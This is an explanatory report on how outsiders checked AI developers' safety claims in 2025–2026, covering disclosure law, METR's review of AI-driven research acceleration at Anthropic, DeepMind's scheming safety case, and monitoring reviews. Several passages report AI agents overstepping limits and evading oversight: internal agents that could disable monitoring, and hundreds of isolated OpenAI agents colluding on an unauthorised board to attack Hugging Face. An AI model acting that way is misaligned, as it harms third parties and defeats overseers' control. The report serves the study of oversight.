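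A company can still be liable for a misleading statement that it words as an opinion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered opinions in documents registering share offerings. It said that a company that writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" may mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer, because readers will assume that the opinion has some reasonable basis. By the same reasoning, the word "believe" would not protect a developer that thought its model could not help make weapons but had barely tested it. The court also said that investors do not expect every fact to support an opinion, so a published safety rating would probably not be misleading just because one employee had argued for a worse one.

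US law protects companies' forecasts if the companies include meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection. A developer could therefore have less protection for a forecast in its first offering document than for the same forecast a year later.

Saying nothing is often legally safer than telling part of the truth. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, although a half-truth can. A developer that publishes nine reassuring results and omits an alarming tenth might be liable, while one that publishes none of them might not be. A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* argued that the law's ban on misleading statements gives companies an incentive to avoid discussing catastrophic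 risk. California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives this worry some support. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as well as later OpenAI research that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other companies will have noticed that the state used these publications against OpenAI, but also that it accused OpenAI of disclosing too little.

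Research on company disclosure is also mixed. In *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994), Douglas Skinner argued that the risk of lawsuits encourages managers to announce poor earnings early, since a sudden fall in the share price attracts claims. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009), Rogers and Van Buskirk found that companies provided less information after shareholders sued them over their disclosures. The difference may lie partly in whether the news would come out anyway. Earnings come out every quarter, but a worrying result from an internal AI experiment may never become public, so the second finding is probably the better guide to whether developers would disclose it.

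Legislators can limit this effect by requiring particular disclosures. Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish their safety frameworks and, by default every three months, send summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use to the state, so they cannot stay silent on those subjects. But the summaries are confidential, and developers may redact what they publish, for instance to protect trade secrets, if they justify the redactions.

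Nobody appears to have measured whether liability makes AI developers test less. Penalties for knowingly false statements give developers a reason to test less. Rules that require a reasonable basis for a claim weaken that reason, because a developer that skipped an obvious test would struggle to show it had such a basis. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer that has promised a test in its framework cannot simply drop it.

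AI developers themselves write the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires them to follow. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI disputed this. A company that had promised less would have been harder to accuse, so lawyers may recommend vaguer commitments when a company next revises its framework.

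## What outsiders found when they checked

Outsiders examined several developers' safety claims in 2025 and 2026, with mixed results. METR did most of this work. In its largest assessment, it tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because models that help build their successors could become dangerous faster than anyone can assess them.

### Whether AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's research

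In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A month later, it wrote in the Opus 5.5 system card that internal measures did not show a sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI.

Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the August report, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version gave the conclusion without that doubt. If a company privately thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a figure is above two, but publishes only "not yet two", a trusting reader may think the chance is closer to one in twenty.

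METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of progress at different stages of training, data on computing power, and forecasts for future models. METR had no access to the unreleased models and did not ask to try them, Brinsa notes. It could compare Anthropic's records with what staff said, but it had to rely on Anthropic for the models' scores.

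METR's main method was to compare how fast those scores rose before and after October 2025. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. METR's main estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was 1.9, meaning that its score rose 1.9 times as fast after that date as before. At that rate, one year's progress would have taken about two years at the earlier pace.

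Including unreleased models changed METR's result, so nobody outside Anthropic could have reached it from public models alone. METR placed models on its timeline by the date on which most Anthropic employees could use them, which let it include unreleased ones. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it added data from newer, unreleased models. These models also made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump.

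| Source of the estimate | Acceleration since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis of models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty, because it covers only errors in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. If the hardest tasks are much harder than the rest, a model that starts to solve them has improved a lot. Different assumptions put the acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. METR suggested two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models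 may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

METR also drew on informal Slack polls, in which employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence about the company's overall pace. Individual speedups this large are compatible with a much smaller overall one, because speeding up one part of a project doesn't speed up the rest. If half the time needed to improve a model goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half goes on waiting for training runs, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster.

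A doubling of the pace would not by itself refute Anthropic's claim, which concerns only the part of the speed-up caused by AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. That percentage is a subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

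Suppose AI is responsible for 80% of the increase in pace. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.8, just under Anthropic's threshold of two. If the pace has tripled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of 2.6, well over the threshold. AI's contribution would reach two only if the pace had risen by a factor of at least 2.25 in total, and METR's range extends far to either side of that figure.

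METR judged the August claim more directly in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

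Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra went further than the review. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Based on her reading of her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". An outsider should therefore be more confident that the risk was low in July, but much less confident that AI had not yet doubled the pace. Whether it had is still an open question, although Anthropic's public wording in August made it sound settled.

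METR also reported, more reassuringly, that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic had said earlier that AI contributed little to the advances behind Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's admission that its most direct evidence for this was also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 is consistent with Anthropic's account if the advances date from that period, but does not establish it.

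METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident of this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including how it measured up to its safety policy. His full statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast, so his agreement can't be treated as purely an admission against interest.

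### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment. This right was much broader than the narrow categories it announced for embedded evaluators on 15 October, two weeks before METR finished. The October terms did not apply to this work, which McCandlish wrote "began well before and is separate from" the embedded programme. METR also described Anthropic's right to redact anything non-public, and said it could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether any findings depended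 significantly on the missing information.

These redactions therefore did not break Anthropic's October promise, but Anthropic has not yet shown how it will keep that promise. Estimates of algorithmic progress do not obviously count as customer data, privileged information or model architecture, the categories that press reports named. METR's first report under the October terms will be a better test. If Anthropic removes the same kind of evidence from that report, the categories are broader than they sound.

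McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. The second reason is plausible, but it creates a lasting problem for claims of this kind, because the evidence that best explains why research has sped up will usually also help rivals most, so a developer can always make a respectable case for withholding it.

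These redactions do more damage than most because they hide the kind of evidence that other experts could have helped most to interpret. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Without everything that depends on that evidence, a reader has mainly the benchmark analysis, which is consistent both with a pace that has barely changed and with one that has nearly tripled. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. A second evaluator who read the same material in confidence would at least give the public two judgements to compare.

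Despite the redactions, METR had sole control of its conclusions and published one that was less favourable than Anthropic's own report. It also disclosed that a member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR added that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety. METR had not reached any conclusion by then, so the decision does not show that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. Readers also have no outside evidence for anything the company says about that split.

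Redaction had mattered much less in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Companies with a broad right to redact do not always use it heavily, but readers can find out only afterwards whether they did.

### METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

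By November 2026, METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year. The first was a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful action that a model takes on its own initiative. In that report, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that this assessment would also apply to future models within a specified scope.

METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, followed up on its arguments, and obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. It endorsed the company's view of the level of risk but had doubts about some of the argument and evidence. Anthropic revised the report several times in response to reviews by METR and an internal team. METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the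 review. Its endorsement was therefore good evidence that Anthropic's reasoning wasn't weak, but it did little to show that Anthropic was telling the truth.

In early 2026, Anthropic made a similar claim about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's report. It also saw a draft of the internal team's review and the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly in most places but not all. METR had measured the abilities of Opus 4.6 and several earlier Claude models itself, so it did not have to depend entirely on Anthropic's description of them.

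METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed the discussion of automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size and the framing and coarseness of the questions. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

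The sample size is a problem even if everyone answers accurately. If 20 randomly chosen employees all say that a model could not do their job, it might still be able to do the jobs of as many as 14% of staff. Those staff might include the people whose work matters most for building the next model.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR concluded that something like this had probably happened, with AI mainly assisting human researchers rather than replacing them. The gap in Anthropic's argument therefore mattered. By August, Anthropic was explicitly estimating the speed-up, though METR's criticism may not have been the reason.

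Much of the evidence for the February report was not public, including Anthropic's own research tests, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave the information out.

When reviewers find a developer's argument inadequate, its conclusion may still be right, so readers should return to roughly what they believed before they read the argument. Someone whom the February report moved from 80% to 95% confidence that the risk was low should return to about 80%. METR's November review is consistent with this, since METR still judged the catastrophic risk in July to be low.

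METR also tested one safeguard directly. In March 2026, it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Such findings lower confidence in the safeguard as it stood, but they also give the developer a chance to fix it.

### Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

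In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how its developers oversee it. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

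Six reviewers spent about one day a week on this argument for three months and describe the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They had no special access and worked mainly from public documents, though DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. They did not try to make Gemini scheme, so they could find flaws in the argument but could not establish what the model could do.

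The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly and for publishing its tests. But they could not tell exactly what it was claiming:

- DeepMind did not define severe harm in the safety case. The reviewers used their own definition, a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.
- It did not specify whether the claim covered only the language model or also the tools, long-term memory and protections around it.
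- It limited the claim to "internal deployment" without explaining whether this meant one team or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android.
- It did not explain what would make the safety case lapse, even though developers deliberately improve some of the abilities that the argument assumes are missing.

The reviewers also lacked the documents that engineers in other industries prepare alongside a safety case, such as an analysis of hazards and their likelihood, and did not know whether these existed. They could not even tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research.

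The reviewers' most important objection was to the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind based this partly on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind described its support as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short analogy with human employees. They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

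The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion definition, which weakens it as an example. The CrowdStrike incident meets the definition, and it shows that a single bad change can pass through ordinary controls and do enormous damage. A model that needs to slip only one change through may not need to be an exceptional deceiver. However, the CrowdStrike incident was an accident, so it does not show that a scheming model could deliberately get a harmful change past its overseers.

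The argument depends on the premise that severe harm requires both abilities. Suppose a reader is 95% confident that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them, and 90% confident in the premise. If these judgements are independent, the argument justifies about 86% confidence in its conclusion. If the counterexamples reduce the reader's confidence in the premise to 60%, that figure falls to 57%, even if the tests were good. The model may still be safe for reasons that the argument does not mention.

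This review lowered confidence in DeepMind's argument and left the claim about Gemini unresolved. It does not report any changes DeepMind made in response. It mainly produced recommendations for future reviewers, such as asking at the start what decision a safety case is meant to support. It also showed that outsiders can find serious gaps without a developer's permission, but only if the developer publishes its reasoning in enough detail, not just a statement that the risk is low.

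### The attack on Hugging Face

California's lawsuit concerns, among other assurances, OpenAI's claim that it kept its experimental tests under constant oversight. The first outsider to find evidence against this was Hugging Face, a victim rather than a monitor. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to a technical report OpenAI released in August, it found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

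OpenAI then let outside researchers investigate on site, and METR published their findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than steal the answers. Because the investigators had little time on site and relied on AI agents, the details are less certain than the scale of the attack.

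Whatever oversight OpenAI had did not stop hundreds of agents from attacking another company over three days. This is much stronger evidence than a failed laboratory test, because nobody designed the incident to make OpenAI look bad, and it happened in the conditions the assurance was about. Suppose an outsider thought OpenAI's monitoring was equally likely to catch 90% or only 30% of such attacks in time. A single missed attack should raise the probability of the weaker monitoring from 50% to 88%.

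Outsiders cannot count on victims to expose every false assurance. Hugging Face had its own systems and its own reasons to investigate an intrusion, but if a model quietly sabotaged its developer's safety research, nobody outside the company would notice. The Hugging Face incident did lead to further checks, including the review in which Anthropic discovered breaches by its own models.

Altman's promise of employee-like access also came after details of the attack emerged, NPR reported. METR and Redwood Research later reviewed OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents as of July and reported shortcomings. OpenAI says it has since fixed some of them.

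### Where checking changed confidence

| Developer's claim | How outsiders came to check it | Effect on confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI has not yet doubled the pace of research (August 2026) | Anthropic invited METR | Lowered, but still unresolved |
| Anthropic: catastrophic risk from automated research is low (August 2026) | Anthropic invited METR | Raised |
| Anthropic: its conclusion on automated research (February 2026) | Anthropic gave METR some of the evidence | Lowered, because the argument did not support it |
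| Anthropic: sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low (2025) | Anthropic invited METR | Raised, with doubts about parts of the argument |
| Anthropic: sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low (2026) | Anthropic invited METR | Raised slightly, because METR found the evidence mostly clear |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming (2025) | The reviewers used public documents | Unresolved, with less confidence in the argument |
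| OpenAI: its tests run under constant oversight (before July 2026) | Hugging Face was attacked, then OpenAI admitted investigators | Lowered sharply |

These cases do not show how often developers' unchecked claims are false. Developers chose to admit most of the monitors, and may have let them check the claims they were most confident about. The checked claims could also be false more often than the rest, since outsiders have good reason to concentrate on the claims they find least convincing. If developers made 100 claims and outsiders checked 20 and found two false, anywhere from 2% to 82% of all the claims could be false.

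METR also did most of the checking, and Anthropic made most of the claims METR checked. If METR consistently misses some kind of problem, that could affect most of the table. Anthropic appears so often because it has let outsiders see so much, which doesn't suggest that its claims are less reliable than those of developers who have given outsiders no access.
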